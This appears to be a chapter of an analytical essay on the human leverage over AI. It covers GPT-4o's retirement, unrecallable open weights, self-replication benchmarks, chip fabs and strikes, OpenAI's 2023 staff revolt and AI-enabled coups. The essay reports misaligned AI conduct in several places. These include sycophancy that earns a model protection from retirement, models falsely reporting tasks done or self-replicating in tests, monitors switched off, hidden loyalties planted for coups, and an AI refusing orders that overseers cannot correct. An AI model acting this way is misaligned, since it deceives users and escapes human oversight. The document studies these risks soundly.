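Nobody has shown that GPT-4o helped bring about its own return, and it didn't need to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models respond to users in distress, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The researcher considered the attachment itself a safety concern. If a developer trains a model to please users and they then defend it, the model can gain protection from retirement without any wish to survive.

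Popularity is a poor measure of whether a model does good, and GPT-4o had a record of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering and too ready to agree. Users in August were defending a different version, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still describes the model as known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November, a member of the company's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

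Other users say GPT-4o helped them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said it had got them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. This is some evidence of benefit, but a person whom the model had merely flattered might say much the same. Telling the two apart would require checking how users were doing months later, ideally after moving some of them to another model at random. Counts of protest posts can't show the difference, and neither can the usage figures OpenAI used to justify retiring the model.

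The protest may have had its largest effect on other models. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, but OpenAI says the feedback also "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. ChatGPT stopped using the old model's weights, but one of its traits passed to its successors because people had made clear that they would pay for it. This was a good outcome if the trait was warmth that helped people, but if it was partly flattery, customers were helping to reproduce that in later models, and neither they nor the company would necessarily notice from satisfaction scores. Altman said in August that he wanted GPT-5 to feel warmer than before but be less polarising than GPT-4o, so OpenAI at least did not intend to copy the whole personality.

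### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could undo the flattering update because every copy ran on machines under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone can download, run and share the weights, and the developer can offer a corrected version but can't make people use it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that developers can't patch weaknesses in published weights once other people host them. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate system meant to monitor it.

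Suppose a developer discovers a serious fault after people have made 10,000 copies, and asks everyone to delete them. Even if 99 per cent comply, 100 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to supply the whole world again. The copies don't have to be running, because a weights file can sit on a disk for years at almost no cost until somebody finds a use for it.

Published models still need people to provide machines, electricity and repairs, but more people are able to provide them. A hosted model ends when one company stops running it, which a government could order the company to do. A published model ends only when everyone who has a copy stops running it, and a government would have to find them all. Human labour may be just as necessary for a published model, but no particular person can end the model by withholding their labour.

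Some control remains because large models don't fit on ordinary computers. Most people who wanted to run a model of GPT-4o's class would have to rent machines, and the cloud company could refuse them. Refusal works best against the largest models and against open, commercial use. It does little to stop someone running a smaller model on their own hardware, or a customer who doesn't say what the machines are for.

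Recent models with published weights, which no company can withdraw, performed about as well on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a company withdraws a closed model because of what it can do in cyberattacks, a similar model that can't be withdrawn may therefore be available within a few months. The developer of that second model can prevent this only before it publishes the weights, because publication can't be undone.

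A few #keep4o users asked for open weights because OpenAI could not withdraw a model from people who had their own copies. They would not have had to petition anyone to keep it. Open weights would also have prevented OpenAI from fully withdrawing the flattering April version of GPT-4o.

### Copying without help

So far people have decided which models to copy and have made the copies, or at least asked for them. A model that could copy itself unaided might need neither their labour nor their approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure how close models were to doing this. It divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up a working copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running without people regaining control. Researchers tested models on 86 tasks in 20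 families, using simulated versions of outside services where they could.

The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. The scoring was generous because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeded in 7 per cent of its attempts would therefore score about 50 per cent. Models were good at using well-defined services, such as those that rent out computing power. They failed the identity check completely, and struggled with realistic security around the weights and with setting up copies that would last.

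Some failures may have had little to do with ability. Models sometimes said they had finished a task they had not started, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to go on. The scores may therefore understate what a model could do if it tried, but they also overstate how well it would do outside the test, because the tasks were simplified.

The UK AI Security Institute's newest published results on self-copying, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, cover 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing, and were still worst at the later stages of setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed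 in real conditions and had seen no evidence of them trying to copy themselves spontaneously. The last point is disputed, since Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models did so without an explicit prompt.

If an agent's score of 60 per cent on the parts were its chance of passing each of the four stages, and it had only one try at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. Real chances would be lower at the late stages, and a single mistake might alert somebody, but an agent that could fail unnoticed and try again would do better. RepliBench is intended mainly as evidence of inability, because a model that can't do the parts probably can't do the whole, while one that can do all the parts might still fail to combine them.

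Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared RepliBench with another 2025 study that did report models replicating. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies' results conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only models available up to mid-2025. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported complete chains of copying in a test setting, in which copies made further copies.

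Current models can therefore complete the whole copying process under test conditions, which the official results from 2025 did not show. Neither kind of test runs long enough to show what happens to the copies.

### Paying the rent

A copy that nobody looks after has to pay for itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for an agent to do this over any period:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

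The cost of failed jobs is easy to forget. An agent that fails at nine jobs for each one it completes must earn enough from that one to pay for all ten. Covering its costs doesn't make the agent independent, though. While it runs on one host, or through an account tied to somebody's identity, the host or account provider can stop it no matter how much money it has.

An experiment with six agents in the first half of 2026 suggests how hard this is. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a memory, internet access and a monthly budget, and treated running out of money as death. The agents' only assigned task was to keep going. Over about twelve weeks they developed distinct habits and changed their strategies when something failed, and the experiment produced its first outside income.

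Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night. Each wake-up cost a few cents, and together they used up most of its daily budget. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. Outsiders gave the agents little help. The agents posted in bulk but got few replies, and at least one person dismissed the posts as "slop". Websites also blocked several of their attempts to make money.

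People also created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested, because an agent could not obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing by itself. Masumori and colleagues describe this help as standing in for an environment that does not exist yet. Their system was a proof of concept that they kept changing as it ran, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger model could earn if somebody designed it to make money. It does show that agents can persist for months while still depending on people for nearly everything that keeps them going.

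But such an agent might never have to break even if enough people wanted to keep it. GPT-4o's admirers were already paying a monthly subscription, and some would probably have paid more. If they had had the weights, a few of them could have rented machines, opened accounts and fixed problems for years after OpenAI lost interest, even if the model earned nothing.

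## TSMC's Arizona factory and the labour behind AI hardware

Anyone who rents machines to keep an old model running depends on the people who built those machines. A company can reuse raters' labels and copy researchers' software at almost no cost, but workers have to make every chip separately, and chips wear out. New supply is also slow to arrive. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, including most AI chips. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it now takes five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process, build the factories and reach high volume.

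### From lithography machine to data centre

A lithography machine prints an AI processor's design in layers onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells extreme-ultraviolet machines, so all makers of the most advanced chips compete for them. In July 2026, an analyst asked whether TSMC was worried that competitors would take more of these machines, since ASML had just announced extra capacity for 2028.

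The wafer then spends months going through hundreds of steps in a factory, or fab. Engineers adjust those steps until enough of the chips work, and much of their knowledge comes from experience. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that customers cannot easily change chipmaker. A customer that switches has to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity, which takes about five years in all. Samsung and Intel are alternatives, but a developer that lost TSMC's output could not replace it within a year.

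AI processors also need memory chips. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's supply, according to Newsday (2026). Another factory joins the processor to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology that might handle some of the work.

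The finished chips go into racks in a data centre, where electricians and other tradespeople have to install the power and cooling. Far more firms can do this work than can make the chips, but delays in it can still keep the chips from being used. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' buildings and racks to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

### Building a fab in the desert

In 2020, TSMC chose Phoenix, Arizona, for its first advanced American site, and it started building in April 2021. By then, the United States' share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from nearly 40 per cent to just over 10 per cent, and it made none of the most advanced chips, according to *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement* (Biden, 2024). In December 2022, TSMC planned to start production at the first fab in 2024 and at a second in 2026 (TSMC, 2022).

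On 20 July 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the first Arizona fab would be delayed to 2025. He blamed a shortage of workers with the "specialized expertise required for equipment installation in a semiconductor-grade facility" (Shilov 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). The company sent hundreds of people from Taiwan to help. According to KTAR, Liu said experienced technicians would train the local workers and stay only a short time.

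The building unions rejected this explanation. The head of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council replied that local workers had built fabs for Intel for decades, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*. He accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in foreign workers it could pay less.

The two sides settled on 6 December 2023. Their agreement covered training, safety, communication and staffing, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023). Taipei Times (2023) reported that the unions had 3,000 members on the site, about a quarter of the construction workforce, and that the deal set up a joint committee that would meet every quarter. The agreement gave the unions a say in how TSMC built the factory, but not in whether it was built or what its chips were used for.

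The first fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. TSMC called this "earlier than scheduled", which is true of the revised schedule, but late 2024 was also the original target, as Gordon (2023) reported when Liu announced the delay. So the shortage delayed the project much less than Liu had predicted, and possibly not at all. The dates fit either account: the technicians from Taiwan may have solved a real problem, or TSMC may have overstated it. If the shortage was real, TSMC overcame it by bringing in other people with the same skill, which is partner switching between groups of humans.

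In January 2024, Liu pushed back the second fab's start from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, citing a shortage of skilled workers and difficulties over American government funding, according to Construction Dive. Two years later, TSMC brought the date forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported. This suggests that labour was not the only thing affecting the schedule.

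The second building has been complete since 2025. TSMC planned to start moving in equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and to equip the third fab from September 2027, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The two years between finishing a building and reaching volume production are mostly spent installing equipment and getting it to work reliably, and Liu said people with the skills to install it were scarce.

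As of early December 2026, the first fab is still the only one producing. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the end of the decade as the target for the third. TSMC was preparing the site of the fourth in July, and it broke ground on the fifth on 4 December without giving a production date. It began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year. The planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion.

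Arizona should have around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for its 2-nanometre and later processes once the company has finished the fabs it has announced, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, with smaller figures for newer ones.) Most of the rest will presumably be in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants. A second site makes the supply less vulnerable to an earthquake or a war, but the same company still runs both.

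Arizona's experience somewhat resembles that of the fertilised clover. While Americans could easily buy advanced chips from abroad, they had less reason to maintain the skills to make them, and the loss became obvious only when the country wanted fabs again. The unions would dispute this, with some justification, since Intel never stopped building fabs in the state. The shortage was perhaps of experience with TSMC's own equipment and methods, which hardly anyone outside Taiwan had ever had.

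### Whether a strike stops the chips

If the people who make chips are a chokepoint, a strike should reduce output. Samsung has provided two tests, with different results.

Samsung Electronics' first full-scale walkout began on 8 July 2024. Asia Business Daily reported that the union counted 6,540 strikers that day, and that the chip division had about 70,000 employees. The strikers returned after 25 days without an agreement, although the two sides were only half a percentage point apart on the pay rise. Samsung told investors on 31 July that it had seen no disruption, according to Jin's *Samsung Electronics employees to resume work after 25-day walkout*.

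The union had claimed clear disruption within days. The market research firm TrendForce disagreed, saying that automated chip factories need few people (*Samsung’s Labor Union Intends to Launch Indefinite Strike*, 2024). But it made that assessment on the third day, so it was mostly a forecast. Samsung also had a strong incentive to reassure its customers. Still, fewer than one in ten of the chip staff had stopped work, which is unlikely to have cut output much.

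Far more people took part in 2026. On 23 April, about 40,000 union members rallied at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex, and many then skipped the night shift. During those eight hours, output fell by 18.4 per cent on the memory lines and 58.1 per cent on the foundry lines, which make chips designed by other companies. The attendance and output figures come from the union, and Samsung declined to comment, according to Jin (2026), in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*.

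The figures seem to measure how many wafers moved between steps, not how many chips were finished. They also cover only one night. The factories run about 90 shifts a month, so a 58 per cent fall in one shift cuts the month's total by about 0.6 per cent, and the lines could make up some of that later. The result shows that production still depends on people being there, but it can't show what would happen if they were absent for several weeks.

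The union then threatened to strike for 18 days from 21 May. Analysts expected output of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, to fall by 3 to 4 per cent at the affected plants, according to All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung*, while South Korea's prime minister warned of up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion) in economic losses. The two sides reached a deal on the eve of the strike, so neither forecast was tested.

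The government had mediated the talks and threatened to use rarely invoked emergency powers to force a settlement. A court had also ordered the unions to keep protective work staffed at normal weekday or weekend levels, or pay 100 million won a day. Wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps, so a sudden walkout can destroy half-finished work. Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*, reported that Samsung wanted about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip staff to stay at their posts, while the union thought the ruling allowed fewer. The strike remained legal, but the workers could no longer threaten to ruin the wafers, probably the quickest way they could do damage.

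They still did much better than the strikers of 2024. DW reported that nearly 74 per cent of voters accepted the deal, which gave an average pay rise of 6.2 per cent and a ten-year bonus scheme for chip workers. More people had been ready to stop work than in 2024, and each idle day would have cost Samsung more. AI had created a shortage of memory, and the company's quarterly operating profit had risen eightfold to a record.

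Chip workers therefore have real bargaining power when they are organised and their product is scarce. This doesn't necessarily give the public any control over AI. A strike at a memory factory can't withhold chips from a dangerous model without also withholding them from hospitals. The Samsung workers also sought and won a share of the profits from the AI boom. Under their ten-year bonus scheme, workers who stopped production to slow AI down would be cutting their own pay.

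Their unity didn't last long either. Workers in other divisions complained that the deal favoured chip staff, and a smaller union went to court to block it. By early June, the main union had reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). By October, the labour ministry had issued guidance that bonuses tied to a share of profit could not be grounds for a labour dispute, as Kwon (2026) reported from a parliamentary hearing. The union's leader maintained that the two sides were free to negotiate over them.

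Repeated strikes could also drive customers away. An economist quoted in *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* expected large technology companies to consider suppliers such as TSMC, and thought they would be hard to win back because approving a new supplier takes so much time and money. Strikers have leverage at first because customers can't switch quickly, but if customers start preparing to leave, the workers may have less leverage in five years.

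Construction workers can cause delays with much less specialised skills. In June 2026, a strike by ready-mixed concrete drivers disrupted the construction of chip factories in South Korea, according to Lillian Chen (2026), *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*. Almost anyone with the right licence can drive a concrete mixer. But wet concrete doesn't keep, so a construction firm can't stockpile it or import it, and a union that organises the local drivers can hold up a project worth billions. Such a strike only delays future chips, since existing factories keep producing.

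### What automation has replaced so far

The night of 23 April was also a rough test of factory automation. Foundry lines lost three times as large a share of their output as memory lines, and Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* attributes the gap to how much each depends on skilled staff. Memory factories make huge numbers of a few standard products, and machines do most of the work once a line is stable. A foundry may have hundreds of different designs in production at once, and skilled staff have to step in at many points.

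The individual lines varied widely:

| Samsung line | Type | Fall in output during the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pyeongtaek P2F | Memory | 3.2% |
| Hwaseong 17 | Memory | 13.1% |
| Hwaseong 15 | Memory | 33.1% |
| Pyeongtaek S5 | Foundry | 42.7% |
| Giheung S1 | Foundry | 74.3% |

The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it, because more of the foundry staff may have stayed away. Even the best result covers only one night, and a line that runs well for eight hours without most of its staff may stop within a week if nobody repairs the machines. The 2024 strike lasted long enough to test this, but too few people took part.

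If the explanation is right, AI processors come from the kind of factory that depends more on people. TSMC is a foundry with more than 500 customers. Its lines may be more automated than Samsung's, so Samsung's 58 per cent can't be applied to it directly.

Automation seems to have gone further in running fabs than in building them. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, while about 12,000 were building the site in late 2023, judging by the union figures. The comparison is loose, since some of the permanent staff are preparing for later fabs and the builders were working on two at once. But it suggests that labour has the most leverage before a factory opens, because the factory may then run for decades with far fewer workers than it took to build.

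Building a fab would be harder for robots than running one. In a finished fab, robots carry identical containers of wafers along fixed tracks, whereas a construction site changes every day and an electrician may do a particular job only once. A robot that could fit pipes and cables there would be a new source of this labour, but it would itself contain chips and, at least at first, need people to repair it.

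AI can also help design chips, but Amdahl's law applies here too. If design takes one of the five years between an idea and volume production, doing it overnight would still leave four. Better designs could reduce the need for new factories by getting more computing from each wafer, though the gains from one manufacturing generation to the next are now modest. TSMC's next major process, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, and the company expects it to make chips 10 to 15 per cent faster than its 2-nanometre process at the same power.

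TSMC can increase supply without waiting for builders. It is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. These measures reduce the effect of a shortage of construction workers, but only until those fabs are full.

### How long the installed chips would last

If every advanced fab stopped tomorrow, existing models would keep running on the chips already in data centres. Cloud companies have typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years, based on how long they expect it to be worth using, but many chips would work for longer if nobody could buy better ones.

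If a constant share f of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. Real failure rates are uncertain and probably rise with age, so the following figures only illustrate the range:

| Chips failing each year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
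| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

Even in the worst of these cases, a company that needed only a tenth of its chips to run its best model could keep it running for about ten years, as long as technicians could keep the power and cooling working. The technicians could also use parts from dead servers to repair the others.

Growth would suffer much sooner. A company that had been doubling its computing every year would expect to have four times as much after two years. With no new chips and 10 per cent failing each year, it would have 0.81 times as much, about a fifth of what it had planned. It could still train new models on the machines it had. If better methods doubled what each chip could achieve every year, its effective computing would grow by 80 per cent a year, compared with 300 per cent if new chips had also kept doubling its computing.

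This makes a halt in chipmaking a slow form of pressure. The Samsung strikers of 2024 returned to work after 25 days, partly to avoid losing more income. If 10 per cent of the world's AI chips fail each year, about 0.7 per cent would fail in that time. In Mohseni's terms, what people would lose if talks failed depends on how long they can hold out. Chip workers would run out of savings long before AI companies ran out of chips. A government or an alliance could hold out longer, and export controls work on roughly that longer timescale.

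Losing the technicians who keep existing data centres running could affect AI companies much faster than losing chip engineers, which might not stop a model for years. A model stops within minutes of losing power, and a cooling failure can shut down a whole building the same day. But the technicians are easier to replace, because an operator can train new ones in far less time than it takes to build a fab, and can move the computing to another site in the meantime.

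## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 and the power to refuse

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back within five days, using only a letter in which nearly all of them threatened to leave. Samsung's chip workers had to threaten an 18-day strike to win a share of the profits from AI. OpenAI's staff had more leverage than any other group of AI workers has shown so far, and they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

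### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its first duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In a statement quoted in IT World Canada's *Altman out at OpenAI; Murati appointed interim CEO*, the directors said OpenAI existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three others also left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

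By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had hired Altman to help lead a new AI team. Staff then published a letter to the board. Nearly 500 people had signed it when the technology site Neowin reported on it, and 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter said they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in *600 employees of OpenAI protest ouster of ex-CEO Sam Altman*). They would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new independent ones and brought back Altman and Brockman. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also signed. He had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he deeply regretted it, according to Hetzner and Ivanova's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI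 cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

The directors held out at first. According to the staff's letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Directors who think that way have less to fear from a mass resignation. But the staff were threatening to continue the work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology, and where the board would have no say. One researcher, quoted in The Guardian, warned that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four remaining directors gave up their seats.

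### Why the threat worked

Few people in 2023 knew how to train a frontier model, and OpenAI could not have replaced 700 employees before its competitors overtook it. The staff also acted together. The 97 per cent of employees who signed the letter had the joint control over an input that Mohseni's bargaining model requires, whereas the raters who trained InstructGPT could undercut one another. Signing also became safer as more people signed, since anyone who refused might soon have had few colleagues left.

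Microsoft's offer removed most of the remaining risk. An employee who resigns over a principle usually gives up a salary and perhaps a career, but these employees could expect to do much the same job for the same boss. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Employees could have signed out of loyalty, for money or out of fear for the company, and we can't tell from the signatures which mattered most.

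Investors also put pressure on the board. They wanted Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Staff alone would therefore have had less power than the revolt suggests. But investors could not dismiss the directors, and Microsoft's new team would have been worth little if the researchers had stayed at OpenAI.

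The revolt showed that the board, though formally a control point, could not remove Altman as chief executive without the consent of the staff it was meant to oversee. No one has shown that the dismissal was a decision about safety. A law firm's review for OpenAI, completed in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board rather than to concerns about product safety. But the staff's letter would probably have worked just as well if the directors had dismissed him for taking reckless risks.

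Some advocates of AI safety nonetheless hope that organised workers would make companies more careful. A reply to the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* objects that workers may not care as much about safety as management does. An AI researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) gave some support for this, saying that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. If that is typical, giving every employee an equal vote could make a company less cautious.

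### When staff ask for restraint

Google's staff had used their leverage to restrain their company five years before the OpenAI revolt. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the staff had won only within their own company, and other contractors, including Palantir, took on the work. Maven grew into a much larger programme. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

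The Pentagon switched partners and the work continued, so only those who had simply wanted no part in it got what they asked for.

The same thing happened much faster in 2026, when a whole company refused. Anthropic would not let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies not to give way to the military, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject all classified work, according to *The Tech Workers Building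 A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026). Military contracts were still a grievance at Google DeepMind in November.

Staff who want restraint are in a weaker position than OpenAI's staff were in 2023. Altman's supporters wanted the research to continue, so Microsoft's offer to hire them strengthened their threat to leave. A competitor's offer doesn't help researchers who want nobody to build a certain kind of model, because they would be taking their skills to another company that may build it. If they leave the industry instead, they give up their pay and their former colleagues carry on. A walkout at one company could therefore slow that company without slowing AI much.

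The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The letter warned that automated AI research might advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

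The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or threaten to withhold any work. Many of them were part of their companies' management, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes the letter more like an industry petition than a strike. That approach may have been sensible, since no single company's management could have granted the request, however hard its staff pressed.

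Elite researchers have won smaller concessions from their employers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best of them drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Brockman also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. It is hard to say how much the researchers achieved, because executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI, and a spokesperson said that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions. At the start of October, the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that its tolerance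 for dissent was limited.

Only a small group has this leverage. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that tech workers in general have lost much of theirs in recent years, especially because of AI. If only a few hundred people at a company are hard to replace, they may organise more easily than thousands would, but the company may also find it easier to buy their agreement.

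### The fears of November 2026

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

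OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had already slowed one in August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model posed critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and might extend the delay in January, as Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

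Employees' fears may have contributed to the six-week delay, but the report of those fears did not cause it, because Anthropic had already mentioned delaying pretraining in its reply to Mills. Six weeks is also short compared with the months it takes to develop a frontier model. But delaying training also held up any internal use of the model, which delaying only its release would not have done. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

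Staff at neither company have publicly threatened to stop training models as a group, the way OpenAI's staff threatened to leave as a group in 2023. Some have resigned individually. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism. A resignation can draw attention to a problem, but someone who has resigned can no longer withhold their labour. Most of those who remain probably believe that a less careful competitor would gain if they stopped. The researcher quoted by Fortune gave that fear, along with commercial pressure, as the reason companies keep building.

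### Rulers also need people who will obey

The power to refuse matters in politics as well. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city to take control of the Soviet government. The elite unit they relied on to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days because the plotters had no willing substitute ready. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His refusal failed because China's leaders had other officers ready to replace him and lead his army in.

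Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could provide that substitute. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or leak it. If AI systems could do their jobs, a head of state or military leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The people who build AI could also give it a secret loyalty, so that a military robot would pass every test and later take part in a coup. A few senior officials might also gain sole use of AI with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Any of these could allow a handful of people to stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

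*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, who can lose influence without anyone planning a coup. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. The paper concludes that this could end in existential catastrophe even if AI improves only gradually and no system is openly hostile.

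One objection is that being needed has often failed to protect people. Slave owners needed labour and got it by force. This is a good reply to the view that usefulness guarantees decent treatment, but the argument about refusal is narrower. Because plantations could not run without them, enslaved people could sometimes make their owners' position untenable, as they did in Haiti, and automation would remove even that possibility.

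Institutions may also outlast the need that helped to create them. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is. This suggests that a country with strong courts and elections could keep them even after automating most work. However, Norway's government still relies on human judges, police and soldiers, and it would need many of them to cooperate if it tried to cancel an election. A country that automated its police and army would give up that safeguard.

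*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in scenarios of gradual disempowerment, which assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and block the construction of data centres. The early stages of disempowerment might provoke enough resistance to halt the later ones. But people would have to recognise their loss of influence while they still had leverage, and the fertilised clover suggests that they might not.

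One reply is that AI itself could refuse. A developer could train a model to reject orders to rig an election or fire on a crowd, and every copy would refuse at once, with a unity no union has achieved. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, much as China's leaders replaced General Xu. *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AI systems would find it harder than people to gain leverage over a company, even if they were just as important to its work. An AI that could refuse anybody would also be harder to correct if its judgement were bad.

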